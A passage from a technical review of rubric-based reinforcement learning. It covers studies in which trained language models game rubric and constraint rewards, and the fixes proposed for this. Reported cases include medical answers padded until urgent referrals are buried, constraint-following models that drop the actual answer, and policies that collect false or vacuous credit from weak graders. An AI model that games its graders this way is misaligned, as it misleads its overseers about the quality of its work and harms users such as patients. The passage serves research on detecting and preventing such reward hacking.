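| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.53% | 85.44% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.06% | 52.88% |
| GPQA Main (graduate-level science) | 25.22% | 33.93% |
| GPQA-Diamond (harder subset) | 24.24% | 32.32% |

No criterion rewarded solving these problems, so the gains count as spillover, but they are less certain than they look. The base model scored at about chance on GPQA's four-option questions, so some of the improvement could come from handling the format better rather than from better scientific reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, the gain is 16 more correct answers from a single training run. Bhattarai and colleagues did not test whether readers preferred the trained model's answers, which could have become more tiresome to read even if the science in them improved.

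Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) ran a rubric-free check in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They trained a small model to rewrite a user's question as a search query. A separate, fixed retriever then found passages, and another fixed model wrote the final answer from them. The reward combined a measure of retrieval success with a rubric for the query, which the researchers derived from expert judgments on about 100 examples. The rubric's four criteria were that the query preserve the user's intent, keep the important names and numbers, be specific, and be well formed.

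Two graders from outside the training process then scored the final answers without the rubric. When the answering model received three passages, average quality (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.743 with the retrieval reward alone to as much as 0.755 with the rubric added. With ten passages, it rose from 0.753 to 0.762. Both graders scored the rubric-trained versions higher at every rubric weight tested.

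The improvement is consistent but small, about one hundredth of the scale. The comparison is evidence about whether adding a rubric helped a policy that already received a retrieval reward, and weaker evidence about whether training improved on the untrained model. There was little opportunity for crowding out in this setting, because the policy wrote only a search query and the reward penalized queries of more than one line or 240 characters.

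In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write research plans, using rubrics that another model extracted from published papers. Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans and preferred the trained model's for 70% of research goals. They judged its plans sounder and more likely to lead to good outcomes, which are broader qualities than the ten specific items in each rubric.

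Two features of the training worked against the kind of decline seen in medicine. Plans had grown much longer in early experiments, so Goel and colleagues penalized any final plan that exceeded a strict length limit, but let the model reason at any length beforehand. They also attached seven general guidelines to every criterion. A plan got credit for a criterion only if the relevant part had no overlooked flaws, justified its choices, avoided unnecessary cost and met the other guidelines. The training in effect scored some of what the experts liked, so the result is a success for rubric training but only partly a case of spillover.

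Even without such measures, rubric training doesn't always lengthen answers. *Autorubric* (2026) took 402 instruction-following prompts with expert-written criteria, held out a fifth for validation, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the rest. The number of validation answers with a perfect rubric score rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, while average length fell by 33%, from 1,097 to 733 tokens. Shorter answers aren't necessarily better, but the result shows that whether training lengthens or shortens answers depends on what the criteria ask for.

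### Following constraints at the expense of the answer

A shorter answer can be a sign that some other quality has been lost. Users often add a constraint that a program can check to their request, such as asking for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice. A program can check for repeated words but not whether the recipe works. Training on such constraints is like training on a rubric that is graded accurately but has no criterion for whether the answer fulfills the request.

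In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, in this way. Its score on IFBench, a benchmark of 58 constraint types absent from training, rose from 25.5 to 44.6. On AlpacaEval 2, where a grader compares answers to general requests with those of a reference model, its score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Scores on tests of mathematics (GSM8K, 84.3 to 83.2), general knowledge (MMLU, 68.7 to 66.4) and reasoning (BBH, 68.7 to 68.9) changed far less, so these tests alone would not have shown most of the decline.

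In one extreme case, a user asked how much a shop should cut the price of its potted flowers to maximize profit, and required a long answer containing several unrelated words. The trained model did not answer the pricing question and instead repeated the required words in bold, over and over.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, repeated the experiment in five configurations, using models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On average, the constraint score rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while a grader's rating of how well the answers dealt with the request fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. The rating fell in every configuration. The smallest model's answers shrank from 485 tokens to 152. Quality seems to have fallen here because the policy left out the substance of the answer.

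Difficult constraints can make good answers harder to write, so some loss of quality might be unavoidable, but the constraints can't explain all of it. Ratings fell by an average of 1.26 points even on prompts where the answers met the constraints both before and after training. The base model had already met those constraints with better answers. Ratings fell more, by 2.05 points, where training turned a failure into a pass.

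A similar pattern appears in OLMo 3, a family of publicly released models. In all three before-and-after pairs that Yoon and colleagues examined, the model followed constraints better after reinforcement learning but answered requests less well. That training also included other tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause as the five controlled experiments do.

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what the reward omits. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and an answer $y$,

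$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid y, x)\;p(y \mid x)$$

The first factor is whether the answer meets the constraints, and the second is how likely the answer would be if the user had made the same request without them. A constraint reward stands in for only the first factor, so a string of required words can earn full marks even though it would be a very unlikely response to the request.

When Yoon and colleagues rewarded the second factor by giving the smallest model a bonus that increased with likelihood, it wrote long, repetitive and highly predictable answers, and its quality rating fell to 1.91. They then gave a fixed bonus only to answers whose likelihood fell within a range. The lower limit was the likelihood of an answer the untrained model had written with the constraints, and the upper limit was that of an answer written without them. Across the five configurations, this raised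 the constraint score to 34.64 and kept quality at 4.59.

Protecting quality reduced the gain in the constraint score from 18.0 points to 7.7, which suggests that a good part of the original gain had depended on giving poorer answers. Pyatkin and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they added a reward model for general quality. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score reached only 30. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model worked less well. At the setting that fully preserved the smallest model's quality, that model's constraint score rose only from 22.22 to 23.00.

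### What separates decline from spillover

The studies seem to conflict partly because they measured different things. Multiple-choice and mathematics tests measure whether a model can find a correct answer, while overall preferences also depend on relevance, length and the number of false statements. A policy can therefore score higher on the tests while its answers become less preferred. The Tülu 3 results come close to showing this in a single model, where mathematics performance barely changed and general answers got much worse.

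The studies that judged whole outputs differ most clearly in whether the policy could earn credit in ways that made the output worse for its reader. Under the RubricHub rubrics, it could add facts and disclaimers with almost no penalty. With checkable constraints, it could earn credit without giving an answer at all. The search queries and research plans had length limits, and the plans earned credit only for parts without obvious flaws. In the economic model's terms, scored and unscored qualities were substitutes in the first two cases. In the other two, the easiest way to earn more credit was closer to doing the whole job well.

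Only the precision experiment by Ryu and colleagues directly tests this explanation for rubrics. The other studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, including the model, subject, grader and intensity of training. Bhattarai and colleagues used the same penalty for drift as Mahmoud and colleagues but a learning rate 14 times lower, which could by itself have limited the side effects. It would help to swap the tests, giving the medical policy GPQA questions and comparing the document-trained policy with its base model without a rubric. If both policies turned out more accurate and less pleasant to read, much of the disagreement between these studies would disappear.

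## How adding up partial credit lets easy criteria replace hard ones

Even a complete rubric would not guarantee that a policy learns to do what matters most, because a weighted sum still lets points from easy criteria make up for points lost on hard ones.

Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for the right triage decision (how urgently the patient needs care) and 1 point for each of ten easier items, such as a reminder to drink fluids. An answer with all ten easy items but the wrong triage decision scores 10/15, or 0.67. An answer with the right decision and four easy items scores 9/15, or 0.60, so GRPO would favour the answer with the wrong decision.

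Suppose the criteria and their points stay the same, but the triage decision and those four items form a group that earns its 9 points only if all five are met. The answer with the wrong decision then earns points only for the six easy items outside the group, so its score drops to 0.40. The other answer still scores 0.60.

If a policy meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, its expected reward under the weighted sum is

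$$E[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Each criterion therefore adds a fixed amount to the reward, however hard it is to meet. Meeting all ten easy items in each answer instead of five adds 0.33, as much as always getting the triage right instead of never. A small model can learn to add reminders quickly, while triage takes clinical reasoning it may not have. GRPO can make this worse. If one answer in ten gets the triage right, about 43% of groups of eight contain no correct triage decision, and in those groups only the easy items affect the update.

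### Higher coverage, less appropriate answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests whether policies exploit this by meeting easy criteria in place of hard ones. For the medical runs, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub prompts for 300 steps, with three random seeds. One grader supplied the reward, and a model from another family, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, evaluated the results on two scales. Coverage is the HealthBench score on conversation-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on the held-out physician criteria, which include, for example, whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text.

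The 4B model's coverage score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while its appropriateness score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger Qwen3-8B fell from 62.5 to 29.5 on appropriateness. When the researchers repeated the 4B runs and saved checkpoints during training, appropriateness had already dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 after the first 50 steps.

The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. One test prompt reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." Of the two physician criteria that apply to it, one requires a referral that is urgent enough without being alarmist or wordy, and the other requires the model either to seek the missing context or to give advice for each likely situation. The trained policy wrote 10,890 characters and failed both. In another case, its advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. This is crowding out, because the answer included the advice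 but placed it where an impatient reader could miss it.

No physicians judged these answers. On a separate set of physician-labelled answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with the physicians nearly as well as an average physician did (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect), though it did worse on complex responses. A grader related to the one used in training also measured a drop in appropriateness, but only of 8.2 points. In comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the base model's medical answers in about two-thirds of the pairs it could decide, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%.

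### Grouping criteria that belong together

The researchers' proposed fix, ProRubric, uses the grouping from the triage example. Before training, a language model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a consultation. It rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause naming something that fails the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. The grader then gives one verdict per group, and a group that passes earns the combined points of its criteria.

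One training prompt comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria, worth 233 points, became four groups: recognizing the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected examinations and scans (36), and clear communication (20). An answer that treats the situation as non-urgent fails the emergency group, whatever else it contains.

A high score in one group can still make up for a low score in another, because the reward adds the groups together. An answer that fails the emergency group and passes the other three earns 174 of 233 points, or 0.75. The emergency group's weight also depends on how many points the original checklist gave the topic, which may not match the topic's importance.

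Inside a group, the price of a criterion now depends on the others. If the criteria hold independently, raising $p_i$ in a group with weight $W_k$ increases the expected reward at the rate

$$\frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

where the product runs over the group's other criteria. Take the triage group, with the decision right 10% of the time and each of the four easy items present 90% of the time. The rate for the decision rises from 0.33 under the plain sum to 0.39, and the rate for an easy item falls from 0.067 to 0.044. If the decision were right 30% of the time, an easy item would have a rate of 0.13, more than under the plain sum. Grouping doesn't always make easy items less valuable, then, but they earn credit only in answers that also get the triage right.

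### Editing answers to see what earns credit

The incentive is visible before any training. The researchers edited the base model's answers to 300 clinical cases in ways that imitate trained policies, then measured how the reward changed, in points out of 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
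| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

A paraphrase changes the reward by about a point, so differences of that size mean little. Under the weighted sum, mentioning a specific item earned 7.3 points, and including the needless test lost none. An answer could therefore drop its key recommendation, add a medical term and score higher. Grouping the criteria word for word removed the points gained by mentioning an item, and the failure clauses in ProRubric made the needless test lower the score.

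Removing the key recommendation lowered scores only slightly under all three rewards, which is not what we would expect from the triage example. If rubrics gave the central decision a large weight, deleting it should have lowered the plain sum more. Perhaps the decision earns few points in most rubrics, or the grader found enough of it elsewhere in the answer. Under ProRubric, many of the answers may already have failed the relevant group, so they had no points left to lose there.

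### Changing the aggregation and leaving the criteria alone

The researchers then trained policies with each of these rewards and with several alternatives. All results are for the 4B model in medicine:

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
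| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one holistic rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, partial credit per group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, which is the clearest evidence that adding up the scores is itself harmful. A holistic rating of the unchanged checklist did slightly better, consistent with Gunjal and colleagues' preference for holistic ratings. Partial credit within each ProRubric group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, so strictness doesn't explain the improvement. Under the more successful rewards, no criterion earns points by itself.

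The results with the new weights count against the compensation account. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, set formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and penalized needless tests. In the triage example, tripling the decision's weight to 15 points would reverse the ranking, because the answer with the right decision would score 0.76 and the other 0.40. Yet appropriateness stayed at 25.3. Either a 4-billion-parameter model couldn't learn the critical decisions even at triple the weight, or the physician criteria penalized surplus material more than missing decisions.

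The researchers conclude that length is not the cause, based on the run with half the length limit. But the answers in that run were still more than twice as long as the base model's, so the run provides little evidence about what would happen at the original length.

A penalty for drifting from the base model kept answers shorter. With the strongest penalty, ProRubric reached 53.6 on appropriateness but only 28.4 on coverage, so the policy had learned little. A weaker penalty lowered appropriateness to 48.0 and raised coverage to 30.5. With the same penalty, the plain weighted sum reached only 27.9 on appropriateness. Every policy trained by reinforcement learning scored below the base model's 54.1.

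Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, raised appropriateness to 66.3. The researchers trained the same model to imitate RubricHub's released answers, each the highest-scoring of six under the rubric. Imitating answers chosen this way evidently avoided the harm caused by prolonged optimization of the rubric. Fine-tuning did hurt performance outside medicine; for example, the 8B model's GPQA-Diamond score fell by 12 points.

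### Why medicine lost most

To compare results across subjects, the researchers used four general criteria: whether an answer addresses the main request first, suits the user's context, includes only helpful material, and separates well-supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows the change from the base model alongside the results of two edits made to the base model's answers before training.

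| Subject | Change, weighted sum | Change, ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

In medicine, a policy could earn credit by mentioning things and by explaining more of them. Science criteria often require a derivation, such as getting a threshold energy from a conservation law. In science, 195 of 300 naming edits left the reward unchanged. The science policy's answers became less appropriate because they added real but unnecessary material. Grouping the original science criteria recovered little, and only the rewritten ProRubric groups made a clear difference.

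Two judge models disagreed about whether that science policy got worse. Its answers to research questions covered more of the literature, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them to the base model's in 262 of 300 comparisons, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the base model's answers in 90% of the pairs it could decide. On these questions, ProRubric's answers covered slightly less than the weighted sum's because the benchmark rewarded exhaustive lists, among other things.

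The results for writing don't fit this explanation. Adding substance earned nearly as much reward there as in medicine, and the same edit made answers more redundant, yet the trained policy improved on the four criteria overall. The researchers leave this unexplained. They also note that science rubrics average 7.5 criteria per question and the others 27 to 32, so four subjects are too few to separate the effect of the task from that of its rubric's structure.

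### The sum or the missing criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues attributed a similar decline to criteria missing from the rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tests that explanation directly, by adding one general criterion to every rubric requiring that the response answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as it did when the original criteria were grouped.

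Adding the criterion to ProRubric brought appropriateness to 43.1, 17.1 points above the plain sum. ProRubric alone had gained 10.8 points and the criterion alone 8.2, so their gains overlap only slightly. Each account seems to explain part of the loss, but 11 points of it remain after both changes. The added criterion covers much of what the physician criteria check, so its success is less surprising. ProRubric adds failure clauses as well as grouping, so it is not purely a change in aggregation.

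The precision reward from Ryu and colleagues doesn't distinguish between the accounts either, because it both scores qualities that the rubrics had neglected and stops high coverage from making up for very low precision.

Some evidence suggests that the criteria matter more than how they are combined. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, changed only how they were weighted and combined, and found no consistent improvement in evaluation. But that experiment scored finished answers rather than training a policy on the scores. Two aggregation rules can rank ordinary answers alike and still rank differently the unusual ones that a policy learns to write after hundreds of updates.

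Easy criteria don't always displace hard ones, and a model trained on a weighted sum can improve on both. In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted criteria by how well the base model met them. Training Qwen2.5-7B on general prompts with fixed weights raised its average score on hard criteria from 3.24 to 5.24 out of 10. Its score on easy criteria had little room to rise and went from 9.37 to 9.51. Some of the gain on hard criteria may be regression to the mean, since the researchers picked them for their low starting scores, but hard criteria improved most for all three models in both subject areas. The criteria a base model often fails also aren't necessarily the ones that matter most to a patient. Shifting weight during training towards criteria that the best current answers still failed raised the hard-criterion score further, to 5.71.

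### Losses inside the rubric

A policy can also sacrifice a quality that the rubric scores, if it scores it lightly. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub chat prompts and had GPT-5.4 assign every criterion to one of five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning helpfulness, communication style and safety. The total reward is then a weighted average of the dimension scores,

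$$r = \sum_d \frac{W_d}{\sum_{d'} W_{d'}}\, r_d$$

where $W_d$ is the combined weight of the criteria in dimension $d$.

The total score kept rising during training while the communication style score stagnated. Because the dimensions overlap, Xia and colleagues used regression to isolate the part of each score that the others did not predict. That part fell for both communication style and factual reliability. This decline in style came from answers that listed redundant or irrelevant material to satisfy more criteria. Scores on the conciseness criteria, which make up about a third of the style dimension's weight, also declined steadily.

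On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a grader compares answers to general requests, the base model scored 61.8. The policy peaked at 70.8 and averaged 67.4 over the last third of training. It lost some of its improvement but, unlike the medical policies, still finished above its starting score.

### Normalizing each dimension separately

Their first remedy, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation, compares the answers in a group on each dimension separately. It applies GRPO's normalization to each dimension, averages the results with equal weight, and normalizes again.

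Suppose content holds 90% of a rubric's weight and conciseness 10%, and a group contains four answers:

| Answer | Content | Conciseness | Advantage, weighted sum | Advantage, separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | −1.41 | −0.74 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | 0.08 | 1.20 |
| C | 0.7 | 0 | −0.08 | −1.20 |
| D | 0.8 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.74 |

The weighted sum reinforces D most strongly, which has the most content but no concision. Separate normalization favours B most, which is concise and has more content than A, though D still gets a positive advantage.

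Xia and colleagues compared average benchmark scores over the last third of training:

| Benchmark | Base model | Weighted sum | Separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 61.8 | 67.4 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA (research questions) | 60.7 | 79.6 | 83.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.4 | 40.7 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 34.6 | 53.8 | 55.7 |

The total rubric reward was about the same under both methods throughout, so slower learning doesn't explain the gains. The method also did better in chat and science than *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which removes criteria at random during training. In medicine, where the rubric weights were already more even across dimensions, the two were close. Late in training, conciseness was higher than under the weighted sum, but answers still got longer. At step 600, the average length of Arena-Hard answers was 4,496, compared with 5,180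 under the weighted sum.

A plain average of the raw dimension scores did worse than the original sum, scoring 64.8 on Arena-Hard. When one dimension's scores vary much more than another's, that dimension determines the ranking even if the weights are equal.

Dividing by the spread can also cause problems, as Fan and colleagues found when they tried to give every criterion equal influence. They used the true labels to rescale each criterion's scores so that the average gap between answers that met it and answers that didn't was the same for all criteria. The share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. When the grader can barely judge a criterion, the gap is small, and dividing by it magnifies the grader's noise. Fan and colleagues got better rankings by capping how much any one criterion could contribute to the difference between two answers. However, they defined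 the correct ranking by the number of criteria met, so their test assumes that meeting one criterion can make up for missing another.

Weighting dimensions equally is also a value judgment. When a rubric covers both communication style and factual reliability, the two count equally, which may suit a chat assistant better than a system that answers questions about drug doses.

### Recovering missing dimensions from a preference model

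Normalization cannot help with dimensions missing from a rubric, and each prompt in the training data covered only two to five dimensions. To fill these gaps, Xia and colleagues use a reward model trained on people's overall preferences, whose score should also reflect qualities the rubric omits. Because this score partly overlaps with the rubric, adding it directly would count some qualities twice. Their second remedy, Residual Semantic Dimension Completion, therefore uses regression to predict the preference score from the rubric dimensions and keeps only the difference between the actual and predicted scores.

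With one rubric dimension, the calculation is short. Let $d$ and $v$ be an answer's normalized rubric and preference scores, with correlation $\rho$. The new dimension is

$$u = \frac{v - \rho d}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.8 and an answer scores 1.0 on the rubric and 1.4 on preference, the rubric score predicts a preference score of 0.8. Subtracting this from 1.4 leaves 0.6, and dividing that by 0.6 gives a score of 1.0 on the new dimension.

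In chat, the average Arena-Hard score late in training was 67.4 with the rubric alone and 77.1 with the preference model alone. Adding the two rewards together gave 78.1, as did treating the preference score as one more dimension without the regression step. The full method reached 79.6. Most of the improvement over the rubric therefore came from using a preference model, and removing the overlap with the regression step added about 1.5 points.

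Arena-Hard measures overall preference, so the test favoured a reward based on preference scores. The part of a preference score that a rubric cannot predict may include the preference model's biases as well as qualities the rubric misses. Xia and colleagues tried the method only in chat because science and medicine lacked ready-made preference models.

### Making credit depend on other criteria

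Some criteria make sense only if another one holds. An answer shouldn't earn much for citing evidence well if its facts are wrong, and a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, build a map of these dependencies for each rubric before training. If the grader gives criterion $i$ a score of $p_i$, the adjusted score is

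$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_j \left(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\right)$$

where the product covers the criteria that $i$ depends on, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that survives when prerequisite $j$ fails. They set it to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 where the criterion would not apply at all. Suppose the grader gives 0.9 for use of evidence but only 0.3 for the facts, a strong prerequisite. The evidence score falls to 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.40.

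Policies trained from Qwen2.5-7B with the new method averaged 72.6 on three benchmarks in medicine, writing and law, against 66.4 with the plain sum. A strict version that cancelled all dependent credit when a prerequisite failed averaged only 64.0. Lv and colleagues suspect that it discarded valid credit whenever the grader wrongly marked a prerequisite as failed. A simpler approach, writing the prerequisites into the criteria and then summing as usual, achieved over half of the gain, averaged over two base models. When people judged which answers fit the rubric better, they preferred the new method's to the plain sum's in 73% of comparisons, excluding ties. These results don't show whether qualities outside the rubric improved, and the method can't make up for a criterion that is missing from the rubric.

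Other strict rules have had mixed results. In *Focal Reward*, Huang and colleagues tried a veto for answers that failed hard rules and a reward that emphasized an answer's worst criterion. Both scored lower on average than the weighted sum for all three base models. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had more success on questions about images. Its reward is zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them, so extra detail can't make up for a basic mistake. The method beat a reward for the final answer alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average over 15 benchmarks, but it also changed how the grader checked each criterion, so the gain may not come from the zero-reward rule.

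Strict rules can also leave GRPO with no reward differences to learn from. When ProRubric merged the criteria in each medical checklist into a single all-or-nothing group, every answer received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets of sampled answers. Appropriateness was no worse than with several groups of criteria, but coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5.

### Training on one kind of criterion at a time

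Another way to stop a policy from making up for low scores on some criteria with high scores on others is to never add scores from different kinds of criteria. Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, divided HealthBench criteria into completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. The reward counted only one of these classes in each pass through the training data, so a policy could not make up for inaccuracy with completeness during the accuracy pass.

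On 1,000 held-out conversations, alternation scored higher than the weighted sum at all four model sizes. The score rose from 0.556 to 0.576 for the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters) and from 0.762 to 0.788 for the largest (14 billion). Lan and colleagues argue that alternation helps partly because single-class rewards vary more than the combined reward, which makes good answers easier to distinguish. Across answers to the same prompt, the variance was 0.16 to 0.20 for single-class rewards and 0.10 for the combined reward. However, GRPO cancels differences of scale, so a narrower spread does not by itself weaken the update.

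The order of the classes affected the score. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 0.746 when a short trial before each pass chose the next class, compared with an average of 0.712 for random fixed orders. The trials chose every class equally often, so the improvement came from the order alone. During the completeness pass, a policy gets no reward for accuracy or brevity, and behavior learned in earlier passes may fade. The reported scores add all the classes together again, so gains in the other classes could hide a loss in one.

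## When the grader gives credit for work that was not done

Better ways of combining verdicts don't help when the verdicts are wrong. Suppose a ten-point criterion requires an answer to explain why a dose is safe. The grader passes 95% of answers that explain it, 85% of answers that only say the dose is safe, and 5% of answers that don't address safety. Saying the dose is safe adds 8 points to the expected reward (10 × 0.80), and explaining why adds only 1 more (10 × 0.10). Because the reward hardly depends on the explanation, training encourages it little more than if the rubric didn't mention it.

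### How much of the new credit is false

Mahmoud and colleagues measured this in their medical and science runs, which used GPT-4o-mini as the weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts per subject. The researchers then listed the criteria that the training grader passed now but had failed at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three frontier graders on their panel reject:

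$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly passed criteria that all three reject}}{\text{weight of all newly passed criteria}}$$

If the newly passed criteria are worth 50 points and all three panel members reject the credit for 20 of those points, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because credit counts as valid if even one member accepts it.

| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
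|---|---|---|
| Wrong passes before training, medicine | 10.3% of verdicts | 4.8% of verdicts |
| Wrong passes before training, science | 19.8% of verdicts | 5.5% of verdicts |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Even if a grader wrongly passes a criterion in only one verdict out of ten, those errors can make up a large share of its passes when few criteria are met. The base model's medical answers met only about 29% of the rubric by weight. On those figures, roughly a third of the weak grader's passes in medicine were already false before training, as were about a sixth of the strong grader's. The strong grader's exploitation rate stayed close to that background level, while training with the weak grader pushed the rate far above it.

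The policy trained with the weak grader improved at first. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and ended at 0.36, while the weak grader's score kept rising almost to the end of the run. On 1,000 HealthBench questions, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

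Larger policies had the same problem. With the weak grader in medicine, policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

### Three ways to pass without meeting a criterion

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the graders' explanations and wrote a sentence on why the training grader had gone wrong. A smaller model then sorted the cases into three types. The examples here are invented, using the patient whose foot turns red after a cast comes off:

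| Type of failure | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Names fever and severe pain as warning signs | Names only fever |
| Implies something it does not state | 34.6% | Explains that raising the foot lets pooled blood drain | Says to keep the foot raised, without explaining why |
| Matches the topic only loosely | 29.4% | States that the redness should fade when the foot is raised | Says that skin changes are common after a cast |

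In the most common pattern, about a third of all cases, the grader gave credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. The grading prompt required an answer to meet all of a criterion to pass, so vague instructions can't explain this. Writing each requirement as a separate criterion should help, but this would lengthen rubrics that often have 30 items already.

The weak grader gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the three types made up nearly the same shares for both graders, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are general limits of checking answers against rubrics. They may be right, but their method makes this result more likely. They told GPT-5.4 to describe only the logical structure of each failure and leave out all subject matter, which would hide many differences between medicine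 and science.

### Credit for content that is missing altogether

A patient who has had a stent fitted asks how often to have check-ups and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says that guidelines differ between regions but asks nothing and gives no schedule, and the grader passes the criterion anyway. Fan and Yoon (2026) call this vacuous credit in *MetaRubric*, meaning a high score on a criterion when the required information or action is entirely absent. The term is narrower than exploitation because it excludes answers that do part of the work, such as naming one of two warning signs.

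For a single answer, the reward that comes from vacuous credit is

$$v = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i e_i}{P}$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the grader passes criterion $i$, $e_i$ is 1 if the answer completely omits what the criterion requires, and $P$ is the number of points available. The sum covers only criteria that ask for specific information or an action. A stronger model reads the answers to decide each $e_i$.

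Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench conversations, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the newer GPT-5.4-mini. In both runs, the training reward rose while the score from a panel of three stronger graders fell. The weight of fully satisfied criteria fluctuated but declined overall, and vacuous credit persisted. Mahmoud and colleagues saw their panel's score rise and then level off, even with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The two studies used different policies, rubrics and panels, and Fan and Yoon ran each configuration only once. It is therefore unclear how often weak grading makes a policy worse at the rubric and how often it just wastes part of the training.

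To test whether credit depends on content, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 make two edited copies of each. One copy left out everything the criterion required but kept the generic statements around it. The other left out only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini passed 82.0% of the criteria when the required content was removed and 93.1% when only generic statements were removed. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 69.8% and 95.0%. On these answers, including the required content raised the chance of a pass by about 11 percentage points with one grader and 25 with the other, so it added an average of 1.1 or 2.5 points on a ten-point criterion. Some of the original answers may have earned credit without the required content, which would make the graders look less sensitive to content than they are.

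A single false pass can reverse what GRPO learns from a group. Suppose four answers to the stent question deserve rewards of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the worst one gets 0.3 of vacuous credit:

| Answer | Deserved reward | Advantage | Reward given | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −1.34 | 0.7 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.45 | 0.5 | −1.51 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.6 | −0.30 |
| D | 0.7 | 1.34 | 0.7 | 0.90 |

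Training now reinforces A as strongly as D. It also discourages C, which the grader scored correctly, because the false pass raised the group's average.

### Requiring evidence before giving credit

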